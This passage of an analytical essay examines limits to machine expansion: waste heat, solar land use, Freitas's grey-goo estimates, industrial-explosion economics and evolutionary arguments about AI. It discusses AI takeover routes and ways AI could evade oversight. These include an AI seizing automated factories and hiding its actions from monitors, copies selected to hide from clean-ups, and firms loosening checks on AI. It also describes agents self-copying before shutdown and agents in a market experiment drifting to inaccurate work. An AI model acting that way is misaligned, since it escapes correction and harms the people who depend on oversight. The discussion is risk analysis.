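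Farming, including grazing, occupies roughly a third of the world's land. If solar panels avoided every farm, they could cover the other two thirds and supply about 200 times present energy use. Doubling that supply again would need more land than exists. By this calculation, farmers would lose no land for the first seven and a half doublings of energy use, then lose all of it before the next doubling was complete. In practice, they would probably lose land sooner, because flat, sunny land near water and roads suits both panels and crops. Panels can share some fields with crops or animals, and they can float on the sea, which would reduce the conflict for a while.

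Energy use would have to grow by a similar amount to cause global harm with either source. Heat from fission or fusion becomes a serious problem at about 100 times present energy use, and the shortage of land for solar panels becomes one at 100 to 200 times. Most people would call either outcome a disaster, although neither would boil the seas.

### Could efficiency keep growth within these limits?

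Energy use can grow more slowly than the number of machines or the value of what they make. Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1 percent a year. He expects this decline to end, because electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Computing has much more room to improve. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k_B × T × ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Zhu and Zhu note that real computers give off many times more heat than this. AI systems could therefore do much more computing without extra heat, but the factories and robots around them would have less room to improve.

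Zhu and Zhu argue that AI could at first reduce the world's total heat. They write the total as

E_total = E_base − E_opt + E_AI,

where E_base is today's energy use, E_opt is what AI saves through better management and E_AI is what the AI consumes. Their example is a cargo ship on a badly chosen route, which burns far more energy than a computer needs to find a better one. They expect the savings to exceed the cost at first, and AI's own growth to overtake them later if nobody restrains it. The ratios of AI-run to human-run production at which their curves turn, 3 and 10, are illustrations rather than measurements. Their argument gives a reason to expect a delay, but it leaves the length of that delay open.

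### Machines that consume the biosphere

Freitas's paper is about ecophagy by microscopic robots. Living matter suits such robots as raw material because it contains both carbon and chemical energy. It is about 23 percent carbon by weight, compared with 0.03 percent for Earth's crust, and ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy.

He begins by ignoring heat. A minimal replicator of about 70 million atoms, with two arms that each place a million atoms a second, might copy itself in 100 seconds. Its descendants could convert the world's living matter into more replicators in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Shortages of certain elements would slow copying, and a shortage of sulphur could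 make it take up to 41 times as long.

Heat is a much stronger limit. Freitas considers the final doubling, in which replicators consume the last half of the biosphere, and calculates the shortest time it can take without pushing Earth above a chosen temperature T:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P).

E is the heat that the final doubling releases, and R is Earth's radius. The first term in the brackets is the power that Earth's surface radiates at temperature T, where ε measures how well the surface radiates. P is the heat arriving from the Sun. The difference between them is the heat that replicators can release without warming the planet above T. To finish sooner, they would have to raise the temperature.

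In the slow case, building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 million joules, Freitas's estimate for foreseeable designs. If the planet warms by about 4 °C, the replicators' final doubling takes about 20 months. They would release about 10¹⁶ W, roughly 500 times present human energy use (arithmetic). By Freitas's rule, heat limits growth for about twice as long as the final doubling takes, so that period would last a little over three years (arithmetic). If the replicators could let the surface reach the boiling point of water, the same design would complete the final doubling in about 12 days.

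The fast case takes about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. It requires machines that release only a thousandth as much heat per kilogram, and a planet at the boiling point of water. Freitas knows of no design that could achieve this. Plants use about 38 million joules to fix each kilogram of carbon, and he doubts that early nanotechnology would do much better than enzymes that evolution has refined over billions of years.

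If the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and keep Earth at 27 °C or below, heat starts to slow them after they have converted only 0.001 percent of living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months. Freitas concludes that defenders could detect an attack by its heat and would have time to respond.

Freitas's model leaves out the greenhouse effect, which he says would amplify the heating and make the replicators easier to detect. A more serious problem is that an attacker could make the replicators consume living matter slowly. Freitas estimates that they must consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of it a year to outpace its regrowth. At the lower rate, they would release only about 0.12 W/m² (arithmetic), which would be very hard to detect in the global temperature. People would have to notice the dying forests or the replicators themselves, though they would have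 centuries to do so.

Airborne replicators are a harder case. In Freitas's "gray dust" scenario, they build themselves from gases in the air, draw power from sunlight and blot out the Sun. They could reach 1 percent of the density needed to blot it out in 1.85 days, and 100 percent only about 3.5 hours later. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them at 1 percent, leaving little time to respond. Sensitive dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of full density, about 14 hours before darkness (arithmetic). As a defence, Freitas proposes a fleet of microscopic robots that drop fine nets through the atmosphere from a million sites. Nobody can build the replicators or these robots, so his confidence in early detection depends on defenders having technology as advanced as the attackers'. Freitas and Merkle later acknowledged that effective countermeasures would take significant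 effort to develop and deploy.

His "gray lichen" scenario most closely resembles an expanding solar industry. These replicators make themselves from rock and run on sunlight. With panels over all land supplying 6 × 10¹⁵ W, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things. By then they would have converted roughly the top centimetre of every continent. Sunlight limits their growth, so better engineering could speed it up only by using each joule more efficiently.

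### Factories that stay in one place

Drexler gave his reasons for playing down the danger in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) sums up the paper's message that systems that do not replicate themselves can do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently. A free-roaming replicator has to find food, process whatever it finds, power itself, move about and carry its own instructions. A factory fixed in place can receive purified materials, electricity and instructions from outside, and use all its capacity to make the product. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to build free-roaming replicators, and an accident in a factory would not turn it into one.

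The reply is strong for accidents, much weaker for deliberate misuse, and weaker still for the expansion of ordinary industry. Freitas himself thought that robots able to consume the biosphere would be so hard to design that they were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. "Exponential" in Phoenix and Drexler's title refers to factories that make more factories, so that production capacity keeps doubling. People can stop the doubling at any point if they supply the materials and decide what to build. But if AI systems also control the mines, the power and the instructions, the network can keep expanding even though no single machine in it could replicate alone. The land and heat calculations apply to that network exactly as they would to a swarm.

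### RAND's study of deliberate heating

Machines can also heat the planet by producing gases that trap the sun's warmth, even if they release little energy themselves. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

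Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described the climate result in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, since survivors could move as far as the poles. But factories can make much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, and these stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave no habitable refuge. Making that much would therefore take a far smaller industry than the hundredfold expansion at which waste heat becomes dangerous.

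RAND's researchers found that an AI system would need four things to carry out any of the three scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without people. In the climate scenario, it would have to direct chemical production on a huge scale and hide its purpose, actions and their effects from international monitors. The researchers therefore thought nobody could do it unintentionally. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they called the scenario a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental.

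The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that killing everyone is the wrong test, because conquerors rarely need to do it. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could then do as it liked, over any period it chose. This is a fair criticism of RAND's scope, but the analogy assumes an AI system that already commands something like an army.

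More importantly, RAND studied an AI system that aims to kill everyone and must hide what it is doing. Expanding industry would instead harm people as a side effect, and its owners might have no reason to hide it. Satellites would easily spot solar panels over a third of the world's land, and ordinary statistics would show the growth in power use. People have measured the rise of carbon dioxide for decades but have not stopped it, because they value what fossil fuels provide. A profitable expansion of machines could continue openly for the same reason.

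## Economic models of machines that build machines

Machines would begin to harm people worldwide, through the heat they give off or the land their solar panels take up, after six to eight doublings of present energy use. At the historical growth rate, that would take two centuries or more. In several models of a fully automated economy, each doubling takes about a year. These models combine real data on factories with the untested assumption that machines can do all the work people now do.

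### When factories can make workers

Economists often describe production with a formula such as

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is labour and A is productivity. If the number of workers stays fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent, because there are too few people to make full use of the new ones. Wear and tear doubles, though, so repairs eventually absorb all investment, and growth stops unless productivity improves.

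If robots and computers can do the work, labour becomes one more thing that factories produce. Doubling the machines and robots together doubles output, and the larger output pays for the next doubling. With robots counted in K, the growth rate is

g = s × Y/K − δ,

where s is the share of output that goes back into machines and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Nothing in this formula slows growth as the economy gets bigger, and the result is what researchers call an industrial explosion. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of such arguments, treats this one as strong but fallible evidence, since weak institutions or some new shortage could replace labour as the brake.

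In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar doubt that any single robot could copy itself. They expect groups of factories to reproduce together, with each machine making parts for machines that make other parts. Humanoid robots might be common at first because they fit workplaces built for people, but more specialised equipment would later replace many of them.

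### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They divide an industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example through phones that monitor each person's work and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a combined factor of 12, which they round to about 10. The tripling looks too high. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant.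 He attributes only about a third of the spread in productivity to things that AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management.

Growth compounds only once robots replace the human workers in the second stage. The third stage is nanotechnology. Once engineers can't make full-sized machines reproduce any faster, they can turn to smaller ones, which can copy themselves faster, much as bacteria multiply faster than large animals. Davidson and Hadshar expect the whole process to start later than rapid progress in AI software and to run more slowly, because a developer can run millions of copies of a trained model at once but has to build every robot.

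### How long would the first doubling take?

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the first doubling time divides the value of a factory by the value of what it makes in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they held, so factories that made only more factories would need about two years to match their own value. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less because they expect AI management to make production two to four times faster, and round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour, which the ratio ignores.

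The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot. A robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories just as quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing the human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about a year.

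The agreement between the two estimates is weaker than it looks, because both reach one year only after large adjustments based on judgement. The note is also inconsistent, since its main text puts the first doubling at around a year but its appendix concludes that the real figure is probably a few years.

### Would growth speed up?

Manufacturers usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience. Across the whole economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve, while production of computer chips has needed only a fifth of a doubling. When robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

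Suppose it takes three. If the first three doublings last a year each, the next three last six months each and the three after that last three months each. The total is

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

for an endless number of doublings. Since no real industry can double endlessly, some limit must break the pattern first. Davidson and Hadshar look for that limit in biology. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines. The comparison is generous to the machines, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a replicating industry has to start from ore.

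They also check whether robots could multiply this fast before Earth ran out of room for them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, and 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴. Experience gained over that billionfold increase would shorten the doubling time to a few days or even hours. But they acknowledge that the calculation leaves out factories, mines and power plants, which already exist in far larger quantities. Solar panels would run out of land after about eight doublings of energy use, and if costs halved every three doublings, a one-year doubling time would shrink only to about two months (arithmetic).

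### A two-industry example

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used more detailed data from input-output tables, which the American economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to show what each industry buys from every other. Binder took the latest detailed American tables, which date from 2017 and cover 402 industries, and added records of each industry's equipment and buildings. He combined these data with von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand.

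A toy economy with two industries, steel and machine-building, shows how the method works. It has 100 identical machines. In a year, each can either make 10 tonnes of steel or build two new machines, each from 5 tonnes of steel. The machines run without workers, and new ones start work the following year.

With 50 machines in each industry, the steelmakers produce 500 tonnes and the builders turn it into 100 more machines. The economy has doubled to 200 machines and can double again every year. Any other split gives slower growth. If 80 machines make steel, the remaining 20 can build only 40 machines, and most of the steel lies unused. If only 20 make steel, there is enough steel for just 40 machines. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the rate at the best split, here 100 percent a year.

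If 10 of the original 100 machines wear out during the year, growth drops to 90 percent. If poorer ore halves what each steelmaking machine can produce, the best split becomes two thirds in steel and one third in building, and growth falls to 67 percent rather than 50, because the machines that build other machines work as well as before. If people take half of the new machines for their own use, growth is 50 percent a year, and the economy doubles in about 20 months.

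With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A records what each industry uses up, D records replacements for worn-out equipment, and K records the equipment and buildings needed per unit of yearly output. A computer finds the highest growth rate g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

### What Binder finds

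Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy with 2017 American methods could double roughly once a year. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, which matches the toy economy only by coincidence. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as he adds one complication after another in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Most entries are converted from his growth rates using doubling time = ln 2 / g.

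| Assumption, added to those above it | At today's operating hours | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

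Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder takes his consumption figure from a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, but he doubts the model would hold during such rapid change.

He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. He writes in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but with day-and-night operation, the series shows the doubling time rising from 0.9 to 1.5 years. That is still extremely fast by historical standards, but the cost of replacing workers clearly matters.

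Today's economy couldn't grow this fast straight away because too little of its output is machinery and construction. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output but would need to reach 17 percent in the mix of output that would grow fastest, and construction would need to rise from 5 to nearly 20 percent. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

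Later parts of the series relax the assumption that production methods stay as they are. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which makes sense when wages are high but slows growth when labour is nearly free. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Mixing old methods with new ones, and removing offices and other things that only human workers need, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. These results depend on much rougher estimates than the yearly doubling does. Binder says that AI models helped with every part of the project, and that he wrote the appendices, which contain much of the method, with heavy AI assistance and less polish.

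### Energy and materials

Ordinary metals barely limit growth in Binder's model, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment for each tonne, the growth rate would fall by about 2 percent. The same increase in oil and gas would nearly halve the growth rate. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal and natural gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

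Energy sets the tightest limit because power plants take a lot of energy and equipment to build. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* raised this objection to its fastest doubling times. A solar panel must first collect as much energy as it takes to build another one, and if that takes time T, the growth rate can't exceed 1/T. Today's panels need about a year, so an economy running on them could not double in much less than eight months (ln 2 × 1 year).

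In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder proposes thin, flimsy solar panels that last one year instead of 25. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. With factories and construction delays added, the power system could double in about 16 days. This is an estimate of what physics allows, because the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, whereas the estimate of yearly doubling is based on methods that factories have already used.

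Building 100 trillion watts of solar power, between five and six times present energy use, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater contains much more iodine and other designs could probably avoid caesium. Copper would run short only after panels had covered most of the land. If Binder is right, mineral shortages would not prevent an expansion that could take people's land. He is less sure about chips and robots, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

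### How fast factories make robots today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that yearly robot output currently doubles about every three years on average. Factories made around 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

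They expect precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, to run out first if demand suddenly soared. Cameras, batteries and most other components are already made in vast numbers. Their humanoid design needs six planetary reducers, one common type, and the world makes about three million a year. If robot makers took all of them, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

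This limit is likely to ease, because reducers need far less precision than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times. If such a surge began at the end of 2027, they think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots running around the clock would work roughly as many hours as 40 million people, a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce (arithmetic).

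The study doesn't refute Binder, because it assumes that people run the factories and mostly leaves out robots that build robots. It describes the years before compounding begins, and Binder also expects a slow start. But it shows that present growth in robot production is not direct evidence of yearly doubling across industry as a whole.

### The missing few percent

Incomplete closure, the problem NASA's designers faced with their lunar factory, also limits growth rates. Suppose a factory at 96 percent closure imports 40 tonnes of parts in its first year. If it doubles production every year, it needs 80 tonnes the next year, then 160, then 320. If the supplier can send only 40 tonnes a year, production stays at its first-year level, and cumulative output grows linearly instead of exponentially.

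The world economy as a whole makes its own machines, so Binder can reply that no part is missing. But he used American tables and treated the United States as if it did not trade. The tables also record inputs in dollars, which hides the fact that lacking a specialised import worth a few dollars can stop a whole production line. Similar growth rates from other rich countries suggest the American data are typical, but those countries also rely on one another for equipment. The model's growth rate therefore applies to a large trading network, and one country or company acting alone might grow much more slowly.

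### Weak links and slow diffusion

The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the least productive ones, the "weak links", hold back the rest. When they freeze the set of automated tasks, productivity growth drops sharply, even though the machines doing those tasks keep improving quickly.

Binder answers that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects machines to master the last tasks by then. The 20-fold figure holds only if everyone can learn the remaining jobs, and he is only guessing that machines will master the last tasks. A 20-fold expansion is well short of the hundredfold rise in energy use at which waste heat becomes dangerous. If one task in 20 resisted automation, growth could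 therefore stall before waste heat became dangerous, and people could still stop it by refusing to work.

Another reason for economists to doubt explosive growth is that earlier transformative technologies did not produce it, as one participant observes in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk. On Binder's argument, AI might differ because electricity and computers made workers more productive but could not make more workers. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right.

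The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and organisations around it. Useful methods can exist long before most firms adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. He expects AI workers to join firms much as skilled employees do, so firms would have less to rebuild around them, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. The comparison is more convincing for office software than for mines and power grids, which need land, permits and years of construction. Even if the eventual growth rate stayed the same, a delay of decades would matter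 a great deal for safety, because governments would have time to anticipate the expansion and decide how much to allow.

He doubts that governments would keep refusing to allow the robots, because any country that allowed them would soon become far richer than the rest. But only a few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and together those countries could slow everyone else. A forum post introducing Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) fairly criticizes Binder's work as a whole for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but revealing very little about how likely it is.

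### Who would direct the growth?

Binder's equation has no term for who owns the machines. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes, in its summary, a NASA lunar factory that would copy itself but remain remotely controlled and reprogrammable. Machines can replicate under human control, and Binder mostly writes about growth that companies and governments direct. He worries that a state with automated factories would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers and could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give one country four times its rival's production. In such a world, owners could lawfully take land and energy from other people, but some people would still have the power to stop them.

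Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to an AI takeover involve new factories and robots, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. They don't estimate how likely an AI system would be to gain control of those factories and robots.

Who controls the machines affects the growth rate mainly through the share of output reinvested in more machines. A network of machines that served no human owner could spend almost nothing on the houses, food and holidays that people want, and so grow at close to the maximum rate. Rivalry between human owners could push reinvestment nearly as high. Binder compares two countries of equal size whose economies could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces twice as much after two years. Very fast growth would therefore be poor evidence that people had lost control.

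An AI system that tried to expand alone would start at a great disadvantage. If it obtained a billion dollars' worth of factories and doubled them every year, it would need about 15 years to match the tens of trillions of dollars of physical capital in the United States (arithmetic). It could not sustain that rate by itself, because a billion dollars buys only a small part of an industrial network, and the system would have to buy chips, tools and materials from suppliers who could refuse to sell. It would save most of that time by taking over an automated economy that people had already built.

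## The argument that AI systems will evolve beyond human choice

An AI system could come to control much of an automated economy without planning to. If companies keep whichever systems earn the most, and those systems help design their successors, later designs may be very good at gathering resources even though nobody asked for that trait. This argument attributes the trait to natural selection, whereas arguments from instrumental convergence attribute it to a system's goals.

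### Competition and selfish traits

The best-known version of this argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers manage to build systems that care about people.

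A "selfish" trait, in the technical sense used here, is one that helps its carrier to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the carrier intends. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males spare all cubs would not last long. Evolution can also favour helping relatives or those who help in return, but Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from systems far more capable than they are.

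He argues, as Lo and Zhao do, that selection will operate on AI systems because their development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Companies and armies will want different systems, which creates variation. Heredity requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones, not that they be exact copies.

Competition then gradually loosens human control. A firm checks its AI's decisions carefully at first, but after a year without mistakes this looks like a waste of money. The firm sets the system broader goals and gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business. Firms also differ in the rules they impose, and an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Once AI systems develop their own successors, a generation might last minutes, and people's original intentions would soon have little influence on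 the systems.

Hendrycks presents this as a hypothetical story. Its step about weak rules works only if regulators rarely catch cheats or punish them only lightly. The web browser, one of his examples of evolution outside biology, also fits the conclusion badly. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because users preferred it, and nobody lost control. Social media is a better example because it suggests that customers can select for traits that harm them. Companies copied TikTok's short clips because they hold people's attention, whether or not they benefit the viewer.

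### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper on evolvable AI in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels describe two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce without permission, and those that survive in their environment become more common. So far, the clear digital examples of the ecosystem scenario are contained experiments such as Tierra, in which small programs compete for memory and processing time.

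Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving from the first kind towards the second. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests it and keeps it if it is promising. The changes can improve the agents' ability to modify themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He is right that this is still breeding, but the breeders no longer choose the changes, and their control depends heavily on how good the tests are.

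Evolution could also work faster in software than in living things. Unlike a mouse, a copied AI agent can inherit what its parent learned, including its notes, memories and retrained weights. It could also add functions developed elsewhere, much as bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up a gene that evolved in an unrelated lineage. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could work out which function it lacks, then find and add code that supplies it.

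Evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched human abilities, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. It gives the example of the rabies virus, which has only five genes yet changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots that reproduce physically could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

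The rabies example shows that a simple replicator can do harm, but it doesn't show that one could overrun the world. Rabies manipulates its hosts without understanding them, but it evolved that ability over a very long time among mammals, and vaccines keep it in check where people can get them.

The summary goes further and states that an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival, because AI systems and people draw on the same supplies. The reasoning is sound for a population that keeps growing, since it will eventually reach the limits of its resources, including the electricity that people also use. But software confined to existing computers would run short of computing capacity first, and would take processing time from the computers' owners long before it took farmland.

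### Why imperfect control might fail

If people try to suppress a population of reproducing AI systems, they might breed one that is harder to suppress. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argue that the same applies to AI, because any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for ways to evade it.

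Suppose that a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running and that one in 10,000 carries a change that helps it hide. A clean-up removes 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. That leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 0.01 percent to nearly 5 percent. The survivors multiply back to a million, and the defenders repeat the clean-up. This time, about 96 percent of the survivors are hidden copies. After the population recovers again, a third clean-up removes only about half of it.

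The example depends on variation among the copies, since if they were identical, every clean-up would work as well as the first. It also depends on the survivors having time to recover. A second clean-up immediately after the first would leave about one ordinary copy and 25 hidden ones, and half a dozen more in quick succession would probably eliminate the rest. Doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a germ that resists one by chance will rarely resist them all. An imperfect control can therefore still work if defenders act fast or combine several independent methods. Borrowed code is a particular worry because a system that can look up a solution doesn't have to wait for several lucky changes to coincide.

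Defenders also have to stop the supply of new unauthorised copies. Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that these copies can increase without limit if a growing authorised population keeps producing them, even when each unauthorised lineage dies out.

Testing has a similar weakness. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about one in 3,300. A million copies that each faced the same situation once a day could still fail about 300 times a day. The result also applies only to the tested version. If a rare failure helps a system spread, such as a tendency to copy itself when a server is about to close, later generations will show it more often than the tested one did.

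### Oxygen and rabbits

People in this debate often compare AI systems to cyanobacteria, the first organisms to release oxygen through photosynthesis. About 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to build up in the air, where it was probably poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. The oxygen was a waste product, released without any goal or hostility. Waste heat from an expanding machine industry could also harm people unintentionally.

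AI systems do not reproduce as cyanobacteria do. A cyanobacterium has complete closure inside a single cell, meaning it makes all its own parts from water, air, sunlight and a few minerals. AI systems need chip factories, power stations and mines, which people run and can switch off. Cyanobacteria also took many millions of years to change the air, and their competitors could not study the problem or do anything about it.

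Invasive species are a closer match in speed. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* bases the comparison on the energy, computing power and data that AI systems and people share. An invasive species can ruin a habitat just by eating what native animals eat, as rabbits did in Australia after a settler released them in 1859. In 1950, Australian scientists released a virus that at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, resistant rabbits had become common, the virus had become milder, and the population had partly recovered. Rabbits are still an expensive pest there, though they never drove the farmers out.

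The rabbits, however, could already feed themselves and breed when they arrived, after millions of years of evolution in the wild, whereas AI systems have run only in data centres that people maintain. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that AI could become feral but never wild, because it would keep traits that people had bred into it. Feral dogs, for example, still wag their tails. Inherited friendliness might slow the change, but it wouldn't last if less friendly variants kept leaving more copies.

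### The case that AI is domesticated

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, is the fullest answer to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this reveals little about the result, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders who kill or sterilise aggressive dogs select for the opposite of selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the minimal sense, but draws his conclusion about selfish traits from blind selection in the wild.

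Boudry and Friederich make the distinction with a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. He compares populations on several features, such as how faithfully parents copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria evolving in the wild are strongly Darwinian, while most computer viruses are less so because they copy themselves without varying.

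Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the textbook case in three further ways. Engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, while biological evolution mostly takes small steps. Ideas pass freely between companies, so lines of descent become tangled. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. Like biologists, Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated today.

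This framework measures how closely a process resembles natural selection, not how dangerous it is. Tangled descent makes AI less Darwinian in this sense, but bacteria also have tangled descent because they pass genes to one another, and that is a main reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. Large jumps in design also make AI less Darwinian, but they make a new system less like its tested predecessor. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible.

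Boudry and Friederich then ask whether market competition could produce selfish AI that no company wanted. Flying became safer under fierce competition, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators investigate accidents. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security and led to costly settlements. Nuclear power became safer too. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well, but they see no reason why this should favour selfishness in particular.

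*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which groups of 20 AI agents solved arithmetic problems for pay. The agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. When one went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. In a market that charged for every word-fragment the agents wrote but didn't penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent in 25 rounds, because working through a sum takes words. Nobody intended this, and the agents didn't know how the market paid them.

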